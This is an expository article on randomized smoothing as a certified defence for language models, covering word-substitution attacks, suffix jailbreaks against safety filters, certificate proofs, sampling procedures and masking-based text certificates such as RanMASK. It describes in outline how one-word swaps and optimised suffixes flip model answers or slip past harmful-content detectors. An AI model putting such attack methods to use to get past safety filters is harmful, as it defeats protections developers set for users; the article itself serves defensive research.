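# Randomized smoothing as a certified defence for large language models, and its limits

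## What a robustness certificate promises

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot change a machine-learning model's answer. It runs a model on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins the vote by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the input can overturn it. Researchers developed the method in 2018 and 2019 for image classifiers, and others have since adapted it to large language models. The original model is the *base model*, and the base model together with the random alterations and the vote is the *smoothed model*. Smoothing only requires querying the base model, without retraining it or seeing its weights (the numbers a network learns in training), so it can be used on the many language models that companies sell access to but whose weights they keep private.

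### One changed word

Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, asked language models true-or-false questions and then searched for synonyms that would make them answer wrongly. One question was "Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than Julius Caesar?" The model correctly answered True, but when "connected" replaced "related", it answered False. A fairly crude search found this swap. It tried synonyms for a few words, asked the model how confident it was each time, and kept the swaps that lowered its confidence, all without using the model's internals.

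Larger models have the same weakness. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes in the prompt lowered accuracy by several points even for the largest models tested. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did about as badly as models whose weights are public. Average accuracy understates the damage, because an edit that breaks some answers accidentally fixes others. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) reports that swapping easily confused words barely changed any model's average accuracy but altered around fifty of each model's answers.

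Part of the explanation is that software cuts the text into *tokens* before a language model reads it. Tokens are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words or punctuation marks. A typo can split a familiar word into rare fragments, and a doubled space can lengthen the whole sequence. But changes in token count don't explain every flip, since Tran also found some where the number of tokens stayed the same.

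A proof about such edits requires a *threat model*, the set of changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make. For the Genghis Khan question, it might be "replace any one word with any other word" or, more narrowly, "replace any one word with a synonym from this list". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prefer the broad version in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, arguing that a defender rarely knows in advance which substitutions an attacker will make.

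The natural way to measure such changes is the *word-change distance*, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. (Mathematicians call it the Hamming distance, or ℓ0 distance.) For texts x and x′ of L words each,

‖x′ − x‖₀ = the number of positions i, from 1 to L, where x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ.

The two versions of the Genghis Khan question are at distance 1. For another question from the same experiment, "Does Mercury make for good Slip N Slide material?", the answer flipped from False to True after two replacements, so the distance is 2. The count does not depend on meaning, so "connected", "unrelated" and "banana" are all equally far from "related". It also works badly for insertions, because one extra word near the start pushes every later word out of position.

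Suppose a smoothed model answers True to the original question with a *certified radius* of 1. The certified radius is the largest change to an input for which the answer provably stays the same. A radius of 1 means that no single replacement, by "connected" or anything else, can change the answer. The model that Formento and colleagues attacked cannot have this radius on this question, because one replacement changed its answer.

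*Certified accuracy* is the share of inputs in a test set that the model answers correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 50 of those answers have a certified radius of at least one word and 20 have a radius of at least two, its accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy is 50% at one word and 20% at two. A wrong answer counts as a failure however stable it is. Zhang and colleagues state the size as a percentage of the text and report certified accuracy for changes to between 1% and 10% of the words. Even at 10%, an eleven-word question allows at most one replacement.

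The same trick can do more harm against a safety filter than on a quiz question. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. People or other language models find some jailbreaks by trying out phrasings, and optimisation programs find others. *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the optimised ones because they are easier to treat mathematically. A common form is the *suffix attack*, which appends a string of tokens to a harmful request. If a detector labels each prompt harmful or harmless, the attacker has to turn "harmful" into "harmless", just as Formento and colleagues turned True into False. A certificate for the detector would state that no change of up to a given number of words to this particular request gets it through.

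### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, divide defences into two kinds. An empirical defence seems to hold up against known attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every change in a stated set. The evidence for an empirical defence consists of failed attacks, and an attack may fail only because the attacker was not good enough. Many published defences for image classifiers seemed to work until someone attacked them harder. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, make the same criticism of the filters that guard today's language models, because claims about the filters' safety rest on red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults.

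Attacks and certificates both bound a model's worst-case robustness, which is the share of inputs on which no permitted change, discovered or not, would work. A successful attack gives an upper bound on that share, and a certificate gives a lower bound. The upper bound can drop suddenly. Chen and colleagues brought it to nearly zero for most of the non-random defences they attacked, after correcting how an earlier white-box attack (one by someone who knows the weights and the defence) handled tokens. New attacks do not change the lower bound, because the proof does not depend on how the attacker searches.

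Some arithmetic shows how much a proof has to cover. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the Genghis Khan question has about 550,000 variants at distance 1 and about 137 billion at distance 2. Trying them all is hopeless for anything longer, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker restricted to querying an arbitrary model can do no better in the worst case, since the one text it skips might be the one that fails. Smoothing gets around this by certifying a different model. The base model may still flip on a single word. The smoothed model takes a vote over noisy copies, and a small change to the input can shift that vote only so far. (The vote is itself an estimate from a sample, so the certificate holds with a very high probability that the user chooses, and not with certainty.)

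It is also easy to read too much into a certificate, which applies to only one input. Certifying the answer to the Genghis Khan question does not certify the answer to the Mercury question, which needs its own run and may not get a certificate.

A certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same on the altered texts it covers, not that the answer is right. Replacing "more" with "fewer" in the Genghis Khan question changes the correct answer to False, but a smoothed model with a certified radius of 1 must still return True, so the proof guarantees a mistake. This happens because the radius counts changed words instead of changes in meaning. There is no obvious fix, and Kezins and colleagues describe a workable notion of "texts that mean nearly the same" as an open problem. Safety filters are less affected, since few one-word edits make a dangerous request innocent. But Chen and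 colleagues note that adding "do not answer this question" can properly turn a harmful prompt into a safe one, so a detector should not ignore every suffix of that length.

A certificate guarantees nothing about inputs outside the stated set. A radius of 1 does not cover any of the 137 billion two-word variants, and a full paraphrase is far beyond that radius because it changes nearly every position. Some of those changes may flip the answer. An input without a certificate may still be stable, because the proof may be too weak to show it.

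### Why not verify the network directly, or train it to resist?

An older way to get a certificate, without smoothing, is to use the network's weights to calculate, layer by layer, how far an input change up to a given size can move the output. If the right answer still ranks first under the most pessimistic estimate, no such change can alter it.

The version that needs the least computation tracks an interval for each quantity in the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of how the resulting bounds can be too loose. Two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes their sum and their difference, each of which lies between −2 and 2. The second layer adds these two results. The second input cancels, leaving twice the first input, so the true range is −2 to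 2. Interval arithmetic returns −4 to 4 because it does not account for the sum and the difference coming from the same inputs.

*Linear relaxation* avoids this error by writing the upper and lower bounds as linear functions of the original inputs, which preserves the cancellation. It loses precision wherever the network is nonlinear. A common component, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Linear relaxation replaces this function with one straight line above it and one below, and the gap between the lines makes the bounds looser. Looseness from early layers carries into later ones. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for some intermediate steps, the final bounds moved by less than 6 in a four-layer network and by 750 or more in a six-layer one.

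Language models are a harder case because they are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention, which multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that finding the exact worst case for a single attention unit, or head, can be NP-hard with as few as two tokens, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP. Ataei also developed a tighter approximate certificate and compared it with linear relaxation on every head of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The new bounds were better on all of them, typically by a factor of four to twenty. This is progress, but the certificate covers only one head at a time, and even this small model has 144.

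How far does verification of whole networks now reach? The field's annual competition gives a fair idea. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list benchmark networks of up to 138 million parameters, the largest being an image classifier of an older design. The dedicated transformer benchmark had between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, after its designers deliberately made the networks shallow and narrow. The text classifier had about 4,000, and it did not read text. It read 30 numbers that a separate language model had computed from each sentence, and that language model was outside the proof. (These are the sizes of the problems on offer, which is not the same as the sizes that the tools solved.)

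In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) verified sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, along with TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. They perturbed one word at a time by slightly changing the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, rather than by substituting another word. Their method certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the previous best, but they still describe the verification of transformers as being "at a very early stage".

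Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a network whose weights take up 1.5 megabytes but whose verification needs about 1.5 gigabytes for the adjustable slopes of those straight lines. Splitting the weights across two processors does little to help, because they take up only about a thousandth as much memory as the slopes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that researchers will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters, but says that current tools apply only to small networks.

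Verification methods can be applied to larger models if they cover only part of the model. Kezins and colleagues analysed only the last step of three toxicity filters, one of them built on Llama-3.1-8B, which has about a hundred thousand times as many parameters as the competition's small transformers. They drew boxes around the internal representations of known toxic prompts and checked whether the filter flagged every point in each box. Every box contained points that the filter missed, but they could not turn these points back into text, so it is unclear whether any real prompt produces them. Even if the filter had flagged every point, the result would have covered a region of internal representations rather than a set of wordings that an attacker might type.

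All these methods need the model's weights, which customers of a closed model do not have. Even a large increase in scale would not solve this problem.

In *adversarial training*, developers generate successful attacks while the model trains and add them to the training data with the right answers, so that the model learns to resist them. Cohen and colleagues called it the most successful empirical defence of its day, but it provides no proof against attacks that the trainer did not generate. It also requires retraining, which is expensive and impossible without access to the weights. Chen and colleagues think developers have so far trained language models this way too briefly to improve anything but the average case.

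Smoothing needs neither the model's weights nor a training run. By Cohen and colleagues' account, Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it under the name PixelDP, borrowing from differential privacy, the theory of adding noise to statistics so that no single person's record can noticeably affect them. They used it to train the first image classifier with certificates on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. Li and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee with tools from information theory. Both results understated how robust the smoothed model was. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues corrected this for the most common kind of noise and gave the method its present name. They reported an ImageNet classifier with 67% accuracy and 49% certified accuracy against small changes to the pixels. At the time, no certified defence other than smoothing had worked on full-size ImageNet pictures.

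## How noise and a majority vote produce a guarantee

The 2019 theorem is about images, where the argument is easier to follow because the noise is just random numbers added to the pixels. Text needs a different kind of noise, but the proof follows the same steps.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list, x, of about 150,000 brightness values, three per pixel, each between 0 and 1. An attacker changes the picture by adding a second list, δ, with the same number of values. The size of the change is the ℓ2 norm of δ, written ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It measures changes to pictures as word-change distance measures changes to text. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1 could alter one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25 each, or a thousand pixels by 8 each, on the familiar brightness scale of 0 to 255.

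The noise distribution is Gaussian, which means that the defender adds to every brightness value an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With ε for the whole list of random numbers, the smoothed model is

g(x) = the answer c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and those of the attacked picture form a cloud of the same shape centred on x + δ. Each cloud has a standard deviation of σ in the direction of the attack. With σ = 0.5, an attack of length 0.1 moves the cloud by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the two clouds still share 92% of their probability. The attack can therefore change the share of copies that get any particular answer by at most 8 percentage points, however erratic f is. If the winner's lead is big enough, this change can't overturn the vote.

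### The certified radius

This rough argument gives a weaker guarantee than the theorem, which uses two probabilities. The first, p_A, is the probability that f gives the winning answer on a noisy copy of x, and the second, p_B, is the probability that it gives the runner-up. Certified accuracy counts only cases where the winning answer is correct, and in those cases p_A is the model's accuracy on noisy copies of that picture.

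It also uses the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from this distribution falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back to the corresponding z. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, since half the draws are negative. As the probability approaches 1, Φ⁻¹ grows without limit, though slowly.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that if p_A is greater than p_B, then g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ shorter than

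R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

In practice people nearly always use a simpler version. They assume the worst about the runner-up, that it collects every vote the winner doesn't get, so p_B = 1 − p_A. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 it gives:

| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
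| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |

A model that is right on 60% of noisy copies gets only a very small certified radius. Raising the noise level σ increases the radius for a given p_A, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, so p_A falls.

### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose first that there are only two possible answers, A and B, and that f answers A with probability p_A on noisy copies of x. After the attack, the smoothed model still returns A if f answers A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. The defender can't measure that share without knowing δ in advance, but can calculate the lowest value it could have, given p_A.

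The guarantee comes from considering every possible model that answers A with probability p_A on the original cloud. If even the model that answers A least often on the shifted cloud does so with probability above one half, then f does too, because f is one of these models.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies this worst model. The model must answer A on a set of noisy pictures whose total probability under the original cloud is p_A. A's share after the attack is the total probability of the same set under the shifted cloud, and the worst model makes this as low as possible. Its set contains the pictures with the smallest ratio of shifted density to original density, added in increasing order of that ratio until their total probability under the original cloud reaches p_A. Any other set with the same original probability swaps some of these pictures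 for ones with a higher ratio, so A's share after the attack can't be lower.

For two Gaussian clouds the ratio is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) ),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The only part that depends on z is δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. So the pictures with the smallest ratios are all the pictures on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. This region is a *half-space*. The worst model answers A on the side where most of the original cloud lies, and B on the other.

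The rest is a calculation in one dimension. Along the direction of the attack, the original cloud is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the half-space has probability p_A if the boundary is at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖₂. On the shifted cloud the worst model therefore answers A with probability

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

This is above one half until the centre reaches the boundary, so A keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the radius in the theorem. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, an attack of length 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the vote, and an attack of length 0.64 reduces A's share to 50% in the worst model.

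With more than two answers, the same reasoning gives the highest share that the runner-up, B, could reach. In the worst case, B occupies a half-space on the far side, and its share rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). Setting A's lowest share equal to B's highest share and solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives the formula with both probabilities.

The argument also works for any other *decision threshold* τ, the share of noisy copies that must give an answer for the smoothed model to return it. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu et al., 2026) gives the radius as σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). For example, a safety filter might flag an input when only 10% of its copies look harmful. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% doubles the radius from 0.64 to 1.28. It also causes more false alarms, because the filter flags any harmless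 input that looks harmful in 10% of its copies.

### How much the bound gives away

No proof can get a larger radius from the same two probabilities. For any attack longer than R, Cohen and colleagues show that there is a half-space model with exactly the observed p_A and p_B whose smoothed version changes its answer. Someone who knows only those probabilities can't rule out that f is that model. Chen and colleagues call a bound with this property "black-box tight". They also show that the Gaussian result is one case of a general budget problem, which they solve for any noise distribution, including those for text.

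But f is not usually the worst model, so a smoothed model may be more robust than its certificate guarantees. If f is a linear classifier with two answers, the certified radius equals the true one. At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues construct a toy model on the number line that answers −1 on an interval around 0 and 1 everywhere else. They choose the interval so that slightly less than half of the noise added at 0 lands in it. Moving away from 0 only makes −1 rarer, so the smoothed model answers 1 everywhere and no attack of any size can change its answer. Yet p_A at 0 is barely above one half, so the certified radius there is close to zero.

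Real networks are somewhere in between. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with perturbations larger than the certified radius. The attack succeeded on 17% of the certified pictures at one and a half times the radius, and on 53% at twice the radius. These are minimum figures, because the attack may have missed some weaknesses. So for at least half of the pictures, the certified radius is within a factor of two of the true robust radius, which is fairly good for a method that uses no information about the network's internals.

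### From theorem to procedure

The theorem assumes p_A is known, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a neural network. The defender has to estimate it by running f on noisy copies of the input and counting how often each output occurs. Cohen and colleagues do this in four steps.

1. Run f on a small batch of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Run f on a large new batch, such as 100,000, and count how often the candidate appears.
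3. Turn the count into a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the lower bound is not above one half, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate, with radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound).

The second batch has to be new because an answer that wins the first batch partly by luck looks more popular in that batch than it really is. Picking the wrong candidate does little harm, because if another answer has a majority, the candidate will almost certainly get less than half of the second batch and the procedure will abstain.

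The third step uses the *Clopper–Pearson* bound, from 1934. Suppose the candidate appears k times in n copies. The lower bound on p_A is the value of p at which the candidate would have a probability of exactly α of appearing k or more times, if each copy returned it with probability p. If the true p_A were lower than that, the probability of a count this high would be below α. For example, if the candidate wins 90,000 of 100,000 copies and α is 0.001, the lower bound is about 0.897. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.63, compared with 0.64 if p_A were known to be 0.9. If the candidate wins the same share of 10,000 copies, the radius is 0.61. If it wins 50,300 of 100,000, the lower bound is about 0.498, so the procedure abstains because the bound is below 0.5, even though the candidate won a majority.

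The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. A model that answers A on every picture has an infinite true radius, because no attack can change its answer. The defender sees n votes for A from n copies, but a model with p_A slightly below 1 could have produced the same unanimous vote, with probability p_Aⁿ. Setting this probability equal to α gives a lower bound on p_A of α^(1/n). With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the certified radius is about 3.8σ, the largest possible for any picture at that sample size. At the same α, the maximum is 1.5σ with 100 copies, 3.2σ with 10,000, and only about 4.3σ with a million.

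Certification is slow because it takes so many queries. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for certifying 50,000 pictures this way at over 1,500 GPU-hours. With a language model billed by the query, certification is also expensive. Returning an answer without a radius is much faster. A separate routine takes the vote over 100 copies in 0.15 seconds and abstains if the winner's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. It abstained on 12% of test pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

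### What the defender has to know

The defender must be able to run f on noisy copies they have made and must know the exact noise distribution, since the proof compares the densities of two noise clouds. A defender who adds the noise knows its distribution, but a certificate for σ = 0.5 would be invalid if some step before f changed σ without the defender's knowledge.

The calculation uses neither the model's weights nor its gradients (the derivatives that show how each input value affects the output). *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states that the bounds hold "regardless of the model's architecture". The theorem also allows f to be random, which matters because language models often generate text by random sampling and can give different answers to the same question.

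The proof covers every δ shorter than R, however the attacker found it, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows σ and the whole procedure. The defender only has to keep the random draws for the vote secret, because someone who knew them in advance could tailor δ to that sample.

The theorem holds for any f, however it was trained, so a certificate can be valid without retraining, but retraining may be necessary to make it useful. An ordinary image classifier is not trained on heavily noisy pictures and often misclassifies them, which makes p_A low and the radius small or non-existent. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base models on pictures with the same amount of noise that smoothing adds. Later researchers avoided retraining by putting a *denoiser*, a model that removes noise from each copy, in front of an unmodified classifier.

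### Which part is proved and which is statistical

The theorem guarantees that if p_A is at least 0.897 and σ is 0.5, no attack shorter than 0.63 changes the answer. But the lower bound of 0.897 is an estimate from a sample and so is uncertain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, stresses the same distinction between the true probabilities in the theorem and the samples available in an experiment.

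Setting α = 0.001 means that the defender's random sample has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a lower bound on p_A that is too high. It does not mean that one attack in a thousand gets through. If the bound is correct, no attack within the radius changes g's answer. If the bound is too high, the stated radius may be too large, and an attacker might find a change within it that works. Over 500 certified pictures, the expected number of bounds that are too high is at most one half. Lowering α to one in a million makes such errors rarer and, with 100,000 noisy copies, reduces the largest radius that can be certified only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

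The other statistical gap is that the certificate applies to g, which is defined by exact probabilities, while a deployed system takes a vote over a limited number of copies. An attacker who stays within the radius can't make another answer win under g, but may be able to push the winner's share down to just over one half. A vote over a few hundred copies can't identify the winner with confidence when the margin is that small, so the system abstains. The system will very rarely give a wrong answer in place of a certified one, but an attacker within the radius may be able to stop it from answering. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear margin. Anyone who uses smoothing in a safety filter has to decide what the filter does when it abstains.

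### Image certificates since 2019

The 49% certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reported on ImageNet was for radius 0.5, with σ = 0.25. That model can't certify anything at radius 1, because the largest radius it can certify is 3.8 × 0.25, or 0.95. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 37% at radius 1, but accuracy without any attack fell from 67% to 57%. With σ = 1, certified accuracy was 19% at radius 2, and accuracy without any attack fell to 44%.

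The figures have risen a lot since then, mostly because of better denoisers and classifiers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a public image-generating model as a denoiser and combined it with a public classifier, without retraining either. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, extended this approach by training the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at each radius, with the best σ for that radius.

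| | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71% | 54% | 38% | 30% | 13% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last row comes from only 100 pictures, so each figure could easily be off by several points. Hedayatnia and colleagues compared their method with a retrained version of the 2022 method, which came within one to seven points of it at these radii. The jump from the first row to the second is more impressive, and more relevant to closed models, because it needed no retraining.

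The choice of σ is still a compromise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tries to ease it by choosing σ separately for each picture. An attack might change the chosen σ as well as the answer, so the method uses one smoothed model to choose σ and certify that choice, and a second to classify the picture. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and their error probabilities add up. On ImageNet, the best version certified 61% at radius 0.5 and 17% at radius 2. A model with σ fixed at 0.5 certified 64% and 0%, and one with σ fixed at 1 certified 48% and 24%. Choosing σ for each picture therefore gave more even results, but fixing it at 0.5 was better at the smaller radius and fixing it at 1 was better at the larger one.

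Larger pictures make the compromise easier. The formula for R doesn't contain the number of pixels, but a detailed picture stays recognisable under noise that would ruin a small one. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling the width and height of a picture is enough to double the certified radius, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. The classifier can classify correctly under more noise because the extra pixels are largely redundant.

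Smoothing also now has a serious rival on images, the *Lipschitz network*, which is built so that its output can change only a limited amount for a given change in its input. This gives a certificate with no sampling and no error probability. Until recently, most such networks had at most 32 million parameters and did poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters and improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at radius 1. But this limit on the output must be part of the network's design and training, so the approach can't certify an existing closed model.

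## Certifying text by hiding words at random

Gaussian noise suits images because changing a pixel's brightness from 0.50 to 0.52 barely alters the picture. A language model's vocabulary also gives every token a number, but these numbers are only labels, so adding 3 to the number for "related" gives some unrelated token. Unless the model is closed, a defender could instead add the noise to the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. But the certificate would cover only small shifts in the embeddings, and an attacker who replaces a word may replace its embedding with a distant one.

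A certificate expressed as a number of changed words needs noise that acts on whole words, and the simplest such noise hides most of them. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, worked out the mathematics for images in which an attacker changes a few pixels to any colours. Their noise keeps a small random set of pixels and replaces the rest with a "null" symbol that is distinct from every colour. In text, a placeholder replaces each hidden word. If the attacker has changed only a few words and the noise hides most of the text, most copies contain none of the attacker's words, so their votes do not change.

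### The masking certificate

For each copy of a text of L words, the defender picks h positions at random, with every set of h positions equally likely, then keeps the words there and hides the rest. The attacker changes r words and can replace each with any other word, so the defender doesn't need to guess which synonyms the attacker will try, and a misspelling counts as one changed word.

Now apply the same random choice of positions to the original text and the attacked one. If the noise hides all r changed positions, the two copies are identical, because the texts don't differ anywhere else, and f receives the same input in both cases. The probability that this happens is the *overlap*. Write C(L, h) for the number of ways to choose h positions out of L. Of these, C(L − r, h) avoid every changed position, so

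overlap = C(L − r, h) / C(L, h).

(If the noise instead hides each word independently with probability β, the overlap is simply βʳ.)

The remaining copies, a share of 1 − overlap, show at least one changed word, and the defender knows nothing about how f responds to the attacker's words. At worst, f gave the right answer, A, on all of these copies of the original and gives a wrong answer on all of these copies of the attacked text. Then p_A falls by 1 − overlap, and it can't fall further. A majority vote still returns A if

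p_A − (1 − overlap) > 1/2.

The certified radius is the largest r that satisfies this. The calculation doesn't depend on the positions or replacements the attacker chose, so it covers every attack of that size. Levine and Feizi estimated p_A with the same sampling procedure as Cohen and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues point out that, as with Gaussian noise, no one can prove a better bound from p_A alone, because f could be this worst-case model.

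Under Gaussian noise, any noisy image that the attacked input can produce could also have come from the original, so the certified radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. Under masking, a copy that shows the attacker's word could not have come from the original text, so even a unanimous vote on the original provides no evidence about such copies. If they make up half of the total or more, they can decide the vote, however high p_A is. The noise must therefore hide enough of the text for the overlap to exceed one half.

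### A 20-word sentence

Suppose the sentence has 20 words and the noise keeps 10. Each word has a one-half chance of being hidden, so the overlap for a single change is 0.5. Certification would then require p_A to exceed 1, so hiding half the words certifies nothing, even for a model that is right on every copy.

Keeping 4 words is better. For one change, the overlap is 16/20, or 0.8, so an attacker can lower p_A by at most 0.2, and the vote is safe if p_A exceeds 0.70. For two changes, the overlap is 16/20 × 15/19, or 0.632, and p_A must exceed 0.868. For three changes, the overlap is 0.491, which is below one half, so this setting cannot certify three changes. The table gives the p_A required for each radius. A dash means no p_A is high enough.

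| Words changed | Keep 10 of 20 | Keep 4 of 20 | Keep 2 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| 2 | – | 0.868 | 0.695 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.784 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.868 |
| 5 | – | – | 0.947 |
| 6 | – | – | – |

The same arithmetic applies to texts of any length. To certify against one change, the defender must keep fewer than half of the words. In a long text, the limit falls to about 29% for two changes, 13% for five, and 7% for ten.

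The base model f has to answer from the words that remain visible. The question about Genghis Khan and Julius Caesar has eleven words, so certifying the answer against a single replacement requires hiding at least six of them. If the noise hides eight, f must be right on more than 77% of copies, but many copies will show only three words such as "people", "to" and "Caesar", from which no model can answer the question.

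Longer texts can tolerate more changed words because they contain more repeated information. If f can classify a text from 20 of its words, an attacker can change about 3% of the text without overturning a unanimous vote, which is 3 words in 100 or 33 in 1,000. Pictures are even more redundant. Levine and Feizi trained a classifier on ImageNet pictures of 50,176 pixels with all but 1,000 hidden, and it classified 61% correctly, compared with 76% for an ordinary network given the whole picture. With 1,000 pixels kept, the overlap condition allows a radius of at most 34 pixels, and the median radius among the correctly classified pictures was 33. With 500 pixels kept, the maximum was 69 and the median 63, and with 2,000 they were 17 and 16. So the vote was usually close to unanimous on pictures the model classified correctly, and the radius was limited mainly by the overlap condition.

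The best setting is usually somewhere in the middle. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi varied the number of visible pixels from 5 to 100 out of 784. With 5, the smoothed model was right only 32% of the time. The median certified radius over the test set rose to 8 pixels with 40 or 45 visible, then fell to 4 with 100 visible, although accuracy kept improving. Their attack on the 45-pixel version had to change a median of 31 pixels to cause a wrong answer or an abstention, compared with 9 for an undefended network. The true median robustness is therefore between 8 and 31 pixels.

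With short texts, unlike with pictures, the defender can sometimes check every copy. A 20-word sentence has only 190 copies with two visible words and 4,845 with four. If f always gives the same answer to the same input, running it on all of them gives p_A exactly, so the certificate has no statistical error. This soon becomes impractical, since a 40-word text has about 850 million copies with ten visible words.

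The overlap has to exceed one half because the decision is a majority vote. With a different decision threshold τ, the condition becomes p_A − (1 − overlap) > τ, and the overlap only has to exceed τ. A safety filter that flags a prompt when 10% of the copies look harmful could keep 10 of 20 words and still certify one change if p_A exceeds 0.60, two if it exceeds 0.863 and three if it exceeds 0.995. As with images, lowering the threshold causes more false alarms.

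### RanMASK

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted this certificate to text in a method called RanMASK. Earlier certified defences for text covered only synonyms from a list that the defender knew, but some attacks use up to 50 synonyms per word, and others use a language model to suggest replacements during the attack.

RanMASK's base models were BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that learn by guessing hidden words in ordinary text. They suited the method because RanMASK replaces hidden words with the same placeholder these models had seen throughout their training. Zeng and colleagues then trained them further on the task, with the same proportion of words hidden as in the later vote. Because texts vary in length, they fixed the percentage of words to hide, whereas Levine and Feizi had fixed the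 number of pixels to keep. To certify a text, they used 1,000 masked copies to choose the answer and 5,000 to bound p_A, with a 5% chance of error, much looser than the 0.1% usual for images.

They tested two tasks on 1,000 texts each. In AG News, the model sorts short news items into four topics, and in SST-2, it labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the smoothed model's accuracy and the median certified radius they reported, which is the largest number of changed words for which at least half of the texts had a certificate.

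| Words hidden | AG News: accuracy | AG News: reported radius | SST-2: accuracy | SST-2: reported radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

The difference between the two tasks is probably the most durable of these results. A news item about football mentions teams, scores and seasons, so a model that sees a tenth of the words can usually identify the topic. The sentiment of a review often depends on one or two words, and with 90% of the words hidden, Zeng and colleagues could not train a sentiment model that did better than guessing.

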